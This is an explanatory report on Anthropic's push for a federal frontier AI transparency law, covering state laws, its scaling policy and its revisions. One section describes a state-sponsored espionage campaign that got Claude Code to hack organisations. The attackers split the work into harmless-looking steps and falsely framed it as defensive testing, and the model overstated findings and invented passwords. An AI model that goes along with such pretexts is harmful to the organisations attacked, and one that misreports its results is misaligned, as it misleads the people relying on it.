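# Anthropic's proposals for a federal frontier AI transparency standard

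## What did Anthropic propose, and what did the law require at the time?

Between October 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, asked the United States to require the largest AI developers to publish how they test for and limit catastrophic risks. The main risks it meant were that a model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or might act against the intent of its developers and users. No American law required such publication at the time. Anthropic and several of its competitors published this kind of material voluntarily, and Anthropic mainly wanted to make doing so mandatory.

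In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed that large developers publish a framework on their websites describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they would also publish a summary of the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards they applied. It would be illegal for a developer to lie about whether it was following its published framework. Small developers would be exempt.

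Anthropic did not ask for licences or for a regulator to approve models before release, and it left most details of the safety measures to each company. It reasoned that methods for testing models go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would soon require the wrong tests. This leaves a gap that Anthropic had pointed out a year earlier in *The case for targeted regulation*: under a pure disclosure rule, companies could "simply declare very weak safety and security practices".

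### Frontier models, scaling policies and system cards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. "General" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a question about chemistry. Anthropic therefore argued that rules should apply to the model rather than to each use of it. Legislators need a more precise test than "most capable", and they usually choose the amount of computation used in training. Computation measures a model's abilities only indirectly, but developers can count it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed in 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, often a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The threshold applies to the total for all of training, which in Illinois includes any later fine-tuning.

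A scaling policy is a company's own set of rules for handling AI models as they become more dangerous. Anthropic has had one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), since September 2023. Under it, the company names capability thresholds in advance, tests its models against them, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. For example, if tests showed that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to guard the model more tightly against theft and misuse. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have comparable policies under other names. In its 2025 proposal, Anthropic called any such policy a Secure Development Framework (SDF).

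A system card covers one model. The developer publishes it at release, and it summarises the model's capabilities, safety tests, test results and safeguards. Outsiders need both the card and the scaling policy to judge a release, because a test score means little unless they know what score would have made the company act.

### The documents

Anthropic made its case in stages over two years:

- October 2024: Anthropic posts *The case for targeted regulation*, urging governments to act within eighteen months.
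- June 2025: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a federal transparency standard in a New York Times op-ed.
- 7 July 2025: Anthropic publishes its two-page "Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework".
- December 2025: Anthropic restates the federal request as California's new law is about to take effect.
- June 2026: Anthropic publishes its Advanced AI Framework, which goes beyond transparency.
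- October 2026: Politico publishes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Amodei's op-ed offered the transparency standard as the alternative to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was then considering. The July framework put the same idea into clauses that a legislator could borrow, and it is what people usually mean by Anthropic's transparency proposal.

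In June 2026 the request changed. Anthropic now held that transparency alone was ["not sufficient"]

 against the gravest risks, a position that Anthropic repeats on its policy page, and it asked for independent evaluators as well as a government power to block or deter releases. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), likened the plan to the testing regime of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies aircraft.

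The October draft is less official than the other documents because Anthropic had not published it. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed the draft after it leaked. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said the draft translated the Advanced AI Framework's ideas into legislative language and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law.

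### What was mandatory in 2024 and 2025

In a March 2025 comment on a draft report by California's working group on frontier models, Anthropic said the law did not require frontier companies to have a safety and security policy, "even one entirely of their choice". It added that they did not have to describe such a policy publicly or document their tests, and that not all of them did.

The closest thing to a federal requirement had been President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which directed developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government, though not to the public. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, leaving only companies' pledges. Twenty leading companies had backed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington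 think tank. A company that broke such a pledge risked its reputation but not an AI-specific fine. Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any AI company was following its own policy.

Anthropic asked for a law requiring what it already did because a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it wants. It said it worried that developers would withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful. It also had a fairly modest commercial interest, because a company that already publishes a framework and system cards has less new work to do under such a law than a rival that publishes neither.

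The voluntary period ended on 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic wrote a new Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirement and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy, which it says may go beyond the law or differ from it.

### The state bills

Four state bills come up repeatedly in the debate. The three that became law resemble Anthropic's 2025 framework much more than the one that failed does.

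California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have imposed duties on developers, companies that supply computing power, and auditors. It also contained a "kill switch" provision for fully shutting down models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy industry opposition. A month later, Anthropic said the bill was positive overall but imperfect, and that it had failed to win enough support.

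California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came from the same state senator, Scott Wiener, and is much less demanding. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and the act protects whistleblowers. Outside audits are optional, but a developer must disclose whether it used them.

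New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require audits or protect whistleblowers, as MultiState notes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

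Illinois's SB 315, the act with the 10^26 threshold, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the California and New York laws do not. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 with support from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

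### Federal law, state law and preemption

A federal statute passed by Congress applies throughout the country. A state law applies within one state but can affect companies elsewhere, because a company that wants customers in California has to follow California's rules wherever its offices are. Illinois lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. On that estimate, similar laws in those three states come close to a national rule.

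Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also expressly forbid states to legislate on a subject, or it can set a national minimum and let states demand more.

For example, suppose Congress passed a statute that required developers to publish a safety framework, required no audit, and barred states from making their own rules for frontier models. Illinois could then no longer fine a company for skipping the audit that Illinois requires, and the company would only have to make the federal disclosure.

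How much state law a federal bill would displace depends on its wording. Anthropic's October 2026 draft would displace SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 but leave child-safety laws standing, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would preempt state laws on the development of AI models, but only for three years, as Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without first setting a federal standard to replace them, and Congress eventually dropped it.

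States can also choose to defer to federal law. Under SB 315, an Illinois agency can designate a federal law that is at least as strict on incident reporting and audits, and a developer may then comply with that law instead. Unlike with preemption, the state rather than Congress decides whether the federal law is good enough.

Anthropic said in October 2024 that it preferred a federal statute, which could preempt state law. But it doubted that Congress would act fast enough, and wanted state regulation as a backstop. Two years later, when Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI statute.

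## Why did Anthropic say in October 2024 that governments had eighteen months?

On 31 October 2024, about a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that governments should act on AI policy within the next eighteen months, because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". That period ended around 30 April 2026.

Anthropic argued that AI models were improving quickly at mathematics, science and programming, and that their dangerous abilities would grow along with the useful ones. A model that programs well can also help someone break into computers, and a model that knows a lot of biology can also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also thought models might do harm by accident or by acting on their own. Legislatures are slow, and Anthropic doubted that Congress would move in time. If governments waited until something went badly wrong, Anthropic expected them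 to legislate in a hurry and hamper progress without preventing the next disaster.

That last step explains why a company would ask for rules on its own products before anyone forced it to. Anthropic feared that people would come to associate necessary safety rules with burdensome or illogical ones, and it wanted legislators to write a narrow law calmly. It gave no examples of laws that had gone wrong in this way, and there are counterexamples. Congress passed the 1938 act that still underlies American drug regulation after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people, and few would now call that act a mistake. So the case for acting early rests mostly on the harm a first disaster would do, and less on the quality of the laws that would follow.

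### The evidence of fast progress

Anthropic's evidence on programming came from SWE-bench, a test of whether a model can fix real problems in software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems from twelve open-source projects. The model receives a problem description and the project's code, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. Anthropic cited a rise in the share of problems solved, from 1.96 percent by its own Claude 2 in October 2023, to 13.5 percent by Cognition's programming agent Devin in March 2024, to 49 percent by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024.

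These scores are not directly comparable. Jimenez and colleagues ran Claude 2 on the full set, and a simple search program chose which files it saw. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* gives Devin's score as 13.86 percent on a random quarter of the problems. The 49 percent is for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human reviewers had confirmed were solvable. Anthropic also gave the model tools for running commands and editing files, and let it take as many steps as it needed.

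Claude 3 Opus's score depended heavily on the set-up. The model, released in March 2024, solved 3.79 percent of the full set under the conditions that Jimenez and colleagues used. It scored 22 percent on the Verified subset, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, which compiles Anthropic's own results. On that subset, Anthropic's models went from 22 to 49 percent between March and October 2024. This is still very fast, but the score roughly doubled, while the figures in the post suggest a twenty-five-fold rise. Some of the difference is real progress, since an attacker can also give a model better tools, but some of it comes only from dropping unsolvable problems.

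The science figures are easier to compare because they all come from one test. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent right after more than half an hour online, when guessing would give 25 percent. Anthropic reported that the best score by a model on the hardest 198 questions was 38.8 percent when the test came out in November 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 59.4 percent in June 2024 and OpenAI's o1 reached 77.3 percent in September, compared with 81.2 percent for human experts. But GPQA only tests answering questions, and someone who can answer hard questions about biology can't necessarily grow a pathogen.

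Anthropic also quoted the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which had found that several models answered science questions about as well as people with PhDs. The institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* describes the test. The institute put more than 600 unpublished questions in chemistry and biology to five models and compared their answers with those of experts who had web access and up to an hour per question. It used only eleven experts for advanced biology, three for advanced chemistry and two for basic biology.

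Anthropic did not quote the same evaluation's less alarming results on hacking. The best models solved more than half of the security puzzles meant for high-school students but made little progress on those meant for university students. No model completed any task that would take a skilled programmer more than four hours. On hacking, Anthropic relied instead on its internal testers, who had found that current models could already help with a broad range of attack-related tasks, but it gave no figures.

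Anthropic acknowledged that frontier models still gave someone building a weapon "relatively small" help beyond what existing software and the internet already offered, but said this help was growing rapidly.

### Where the eighteen months came from

Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at eighteen months. The closest thing to an explanation is an earlier warning, mentioned in the same post, that frontier models might pose real cyber and weapons risks "within 2-3 years". Amodei had given the Senate that estimate on 25 July 2023, so the risks might begin between July 2025 and July 2026. The eighteen months ran out near the end of that range. Anthropic said in 2024 that the risks were now "substantially closer", but it did not say that it had changed its estimate.

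The 2023 estimate had somewhat more support. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei described a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts tested whether models could supply the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon. The models of the time could supply some steps, "incompletely and unreliably". To extrapolate from this, Amodei treated the power of an AI system as the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the training methods. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of about six- to twentyfold a year.

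Growth on that scale makes it plausible that a model which fills in some of the steps will soon fill in all of them. Growth alone was not enough to predict when, because nobody knew how much more power the missing steps required. If they required a hundred times as much, reaching that level would take more than two and a half years at the low rate and about a year and a half at the high rate.

Anthropic presented the eighteen months as a deadline for governments, and it looks more like a political timetable than a calculation of risk. A deadline makes sense only if waiting is dangerous, so it implies a forecast, but a loose one. Anthropic said in the same post that it did not know exactly when the real dangers would arrive. It also wanted legislators, companies and safety advocates to work out a regulatory framework "over the next year", which would leave about six months to pass one.

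The evidence supported acting quickly, but Anthropic could have used it to argue for twelve months or three years as easily as eighteen months. To derive a deadline, Anthropic would have needed to estimate how capable a model must be before it is dangerous, how fast models were approaching that point, and how long a new law takes to change what companies do. Benchmark scores provide some evidence of how fast models were improving, but none for the other two estimates.

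### The complaint about SB 1047

Some people who shared Anthropic's worries thought its actions didn't match them. *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Anthropic's head of communications kept warning about overregulation and that the company had joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account sympathetic to the bill, was milder, saying that Anthropic "dithered" over an earlier version but eventually supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

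Anthropic's support for the bill was lukewarm. Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August 2024, after the legislature had amended the bill partly in response to Anthropic's suggestions. *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (Waters, 2024) reported that Amodei said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this" and still found parts of it concerning or ambiguous. Ten weeks later, after Newsom had vetoed the bill, the company told governments that they had eighteen months. Enacting the bill could have taken very little of that time.

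In October 2024 Anthropic had said little more than that the bill was imperfect. Amodei explained more fully in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless work while missing the main risks. He said Anthropic had run into this problem with its own scaling policy. When a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, he wrote, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

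This is a good reason to be wary of detailed statutes, but a weaker reason for holding back on SB 1047, since Anthropic had already judged the amended bill probably worth having. No one can know whether stronger support would have changed Newsom's mind.

Anthropic's requests had also become milder as the danger it predicted came nearer. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei said that new models should have to pass a rigorous set of safety tests before release, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. The 2024 post did not ask for such a requirement. Amodei later said that the milder measures never seemed sufficient but "felt like all that was possible" at the time. That may well be true of Congress, but California's legislature had just passed a stronger bill.

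### What governments had enacted by 30 April 2026

Congress had enacted nothing on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Electe had summarised the warning when it was new in a newsletter article, *Anthropic Urges Proactive AI Regulation as Technology Advances*. In June 2026 it added an editor's note observing that the window had closed without a unified federal framework.

The states did better. By the end of the eighteen months, California's SB 53 was in force and New York had enacted the RAISE Act, though it did not yet bind anyone. Illinois missed the deadline by about two months.

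The European Union had passed its AI Act before Anthropic published its warning. The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and cover American companies that offer their models in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and Anthropic's *Policy* page lists the code among the transparency rules the company has advocated. But the European Commission was not due to gain the power to fine developers of these models until August 2026.

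Anthropic preferred a federal law, but the United States instead had a state-level backstop working in one state. The hasty, badly made law that Anthropic feared had not appeared either, but no AI catastrophe had occurred to provoke one, so that part of the argument remains untested.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The risks were arriving roughly when predicted, at least in computer security. In mid-September 2025, twenty-six months after Amodei's testimony, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic published the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and said with "high confidence" that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies,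 banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

Human operators chose the targets and built a system that passed tasks to Claude. They split the attack into small steps that each looked harmless, and they told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies.

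Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing and carrying out the break-in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The percentage measures effort, though, and humans still made the most important decisions. They picked the victims, approved each move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take.

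The campaign also showed that the models of 2025 were not yet fully reliable. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. They used mostly ordinary, freely available hacking tools, which meant that the attack involved little technical novelty but also that other groups could probably assemble something similar.

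Almost everything known about the operation comes from Anthropic, which could see what the attackers did with Claude but not what else they used. The day after publication, the company corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands in total, often several per second. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, lists the campaign and attributes it a little more cautiously, to a "likely China nexus" group.

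British government tests show the same trend. The models' success rate on apprentice-level security tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures the length of a security task by how long an expert would need to do it, and found that the length models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold in eighteen months.

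### Claude Mythos Preview

Much stronger evidence came on 7 April 2026, three weeks before the eighteen months ran out, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it would give access only to selected companies and organisations, so that they could fix their software before similar models became common. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's tests of the model over the previous month. When asked to look for security flaws, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs,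 cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program and had a working attack the next morning.

An attacker who finds a flaw also needs code that exploits it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the same set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

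Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. The 2024 post had predicted that dangerous abilities would emerge as general abilities improved.

The timing was harder to predict. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 already scored 81 percent on SWE-bench Verified, by Keenable's count. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page puts the test's error rate at 5 to 10 percent, so there was little room left for improvement. Yet Opus 4.6 almost never managed to write an exploit by itself. Someone watching the benchmark that Anthropic cited in 2024 would have seen scores level off just before the ability that mattered most, writing exploits, rose sharply. This is a reason both to prepare early and to distrust any specific number of months.

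At first, outsiders could not verify much of this, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic could not safely describe them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) provided more evidence in May. By then, Anthropic and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. In a separate scan of over a thousand open-source projects, the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws that it found while testing the model. The AI Security Institute reported that no earlier model had completed both of its simulated multi-step attacks.

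Repairs were much slower than discoveries. Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Until someone repairs a flaw, an attacker with a similar model can find it too.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back voluntarily. SB 53 would have let the company release it to everyone as long as it published the required documents and followed its own framework. The restriction gave defenders a head start of less than six months. According to Crosley's *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's testers reported on 29 September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, wrote working exploits at about the same rate as Mythos Preview on one standard test.

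No comparable event occurred in biology, the danger Amodei had stressed most in 2023. The British tests did find that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before, which is closer to the real concern than a multiple-choice score. But in June 2026, after the eighteen months were over, Amodei still wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

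## How was a voluntary scaling policy supposed to become law?

Anthropic already had a model for the law it wanted in its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it had followed for a year. It published a second version on 15 October 2024, two weeks before it told governments that they had eighteen months to act. A law could require every large developer to have such a policy and follow it. The effect would depend largely on what happens when a company wants to change its policy, and Anthropic has since changed its own a great deal.

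### How the policy worked in 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) grouped safeguards into graded sets called AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. Each set had one part meant to prevent misuse of a model and another meant to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In October 2024 all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, which meant, for example, that Anthropic trained them to refuse harmful requests and had enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves.

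The policy set two capability thresholds. The weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with roughly an undergraduate science education to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic would judge this by comparing what such a person, given money and up to a year, could do with the model and with the online resources of 2023. A model that crossed the threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and keep out criminals, terrorists and most other thieves, though not a foreign government that specifically targeted the company.

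The other threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by doing all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or by dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train the best models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, that better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8 a year, and that improvements made after training had added a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold a year. Dramatic acceleration meant two years of such growth within one year, or roughly 1,000-fold.

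Anthropic's scaling policy set no threshold for hacking. Anthropic did not yet know what level of skill should trigger which safeguards, so it promised only to keep assessing models' hacking ability. Hacking later became the first area in which a model was so capable that Anthropic held it back from general release.

Anthropic would run a full set of tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, or six months of improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompting. At the growth rates Anthropic assumed, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, so either rule would lead to full tests roughly twice a year.

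In a full test, Anthropic had to work out how attackers might use the model and then test it for the skills those attacks would require. The testers used versions without the usual safety training, since an attacker might find a way around it. They also had to forecast whether the model would improve much before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The tests are often inconclusive, and without this rule a company could treat every unclear result as a pass.

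If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was theft, delete the weights. It would also stop training equally or more capable models until its security was good enough, which people usually call the pause commitment.

Most decisions stayed inside the company. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate, and then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. About once a year, Anthropic would pay a third party to review whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

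### Why Anthropic called the policy a prototype

Anthropic described scaling policies as a "prototype" for regulation, not a substitute for it. One reason was that "if-then" rules limit costs, because a company only has to take expensive precautions once a model is capable enough to need them and can clear other models with quick tests. Anthropic also said the RSP had changed how the company worked. Companies normally build defences after something has gone wrong, but Anthropic's security and testing teams had to hire faster to be ready for the next threshold, and the company had to make vague worries about misuse specific enough to test.

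Anthropic argued from its own experience that a company could follow such a policy and stay competitive. According to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a review of the first year found only small lapses, such as a set of evaluations completed three days late. But no model had yet crossed a threshold, so while Anthropic had shown that it could carry out the testing, it had not yet had to choose between its policy and an important product.

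Anthropic still wanted a law because the public would demand some assurance that companies were keeping their promises. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The analysis also notes that these frameworks had become a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

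### What Anthropic asked for in 2024 and in 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic named three elements of an effective law: transparency, incentives for good safety practice, and simplicity. For transparency, companies would publish their policies and their risk evaluations of each new generation of models. Anthropic also proposed "some mechanism to verify the accuracy of these statements", but did not say who would verify them.

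Anthropic intended the incentives to stop companies from satisfying a rule that only required disclosure with a very weak policy. It suggested that a regulator could list the dangers every policy had to address and leave the details to companies, or set standards for the policies themselves. The government could also compare the policies and hold a company to account if its policy was obviously weaker than the best practice among its competitors. Anthropic was unsure which of these would work best, but it felt strongly that the rules should be able to change as the technology did.

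Simplicity meant that a law should be easy to understand and impose no burdens unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Nine months later, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* made the duty to publish more precise. A company would have to "develop and follow" a Secure Development Framework (SDF) and post the current version on its website. The proposal no longer included outside verification. Each company would certify its own compliance, and Anthropic expected that the ban on lying about compliance would allow existing whistleblower protections to apply. In practice, employees would be the main check on whether a company was telling the truth.

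California's SB 53 has the same weakness. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The incentives for a strong policy had almost disappeared too. The 2025 framework kept one part of the 2024 list by naming the risks that every SDF must cover. It also refers to "unreasonable" risks, but it does not define the word or give anyone the job of applying it. Suppose a company wrote that it would test its models for weapons risks once a year and take whatever measures its chief executive thought appropriate. If it also named a responsible officer, described how employees could raise concerns and explained how it would amend the document, it would meet nearly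 every requirement for an SDF.

Anthropic's main reason for leaving out standards was that testing methods change too quickly to fix in law. It also presented transparency as an interim step while industry, government and academics worked out agreed standards, which might take "months to years". In the meantime, the published documents would give legislators evidence about whether they needed to do more, and would let the public tell responsible companies from irresponsible ones. This could give a company some incentive to strengthen a policy that made it look bad, but only if customers, investors or legislators read the policies and act on what they find.

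These are reasonable arguments against writing particular tests into a statute, but they do not explain why Anthropic dropped outside verification. Anthropic gave no other reason. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without deciding which tests it should run, and Anthropic had promised to commission this kind of review of its own RSP. It may have thought there were too few qualified auditors, or that Congress would not accept the requirement. Amodei later said that Anthropic's earlier proposals in general were mild because of the political climate, but Anthropic did not say so in July 2025.

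### What a company owes when it can rewrite its own rules

A company required to follow its own published policy could still avoid a violation by changing the policy first. Under the 2025 framework, an SDF would have to describe the process for modifying it, and the company would have to keep copies of old versions for at least five years. The framework would not require the company to give notice of a change, explain it, or publish the old version next to the new one, and it would not prevent the company from weakening the policy.

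The duty would still have some effect. If a company's policy required the board to approve changes, an executive could not quietly ignore an inconvenient rule just before a release. The company would have to ask the board to change the rule, and the public could then see the new text. Anyone who had saved the old version could show that the policy had changed.

Anthropic's 2025 revisions to its scaling policy are a good test, because two of them came shortly before it first had to apply ASL-3. The company had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it developed models that needed ASL-3. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and in May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's page of past versions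 did not highlight the change, although a marked-up copy linked from that page discussed it.

The other revision took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. Until then, ASL-3 security was supposed to protect the weights against most of Anthropic's own employees, and the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded one. It considered that more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft.

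That argument may well be right, but Anthropic was relaxing a standard days before having to meet it, which is when an outside opinion would be most useful. Under the 2025 framework, Anthropic could have made both changes by following its own amendment process and posting the new text.

### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its 2024 RSP with version 3.0. The 2024 policy had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Many of the stronger measures for more capable models, including security against the most capable foreign governments, became recommendations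 to the industry that Anthropic could not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic kept some of its promises to delay, with conditions. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it cannot yet match their safeguards.

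In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic (2026) explained why the old approach had not worked as hoped. Thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results were unlikely to persuade many of them. The federal government had also become less interested in safety rules, and one company might be unable to provide some of the protections that later models might need.

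The main argument was that if Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The old policy had partly allowed for this in a footnote, where Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

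Williams and Freund thought the footnote had made the old commitments conditional in principle, but they still saw a change. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker ones and will add more if others do or if it has a clear lead. They also worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. After studying the new policy they became more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and partly because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

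Anthropic also added new disclosures. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it considers the risk justified. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it thinks they pose significantly more risk than its public ones. An outside expert must review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals, an idea Anthropic said it had borrowed from the transparency approach it had been advocating for legislation. The RSP therefore came to look more like Anthropic's legislative proposal, with more publication and fewer fixed obligations.

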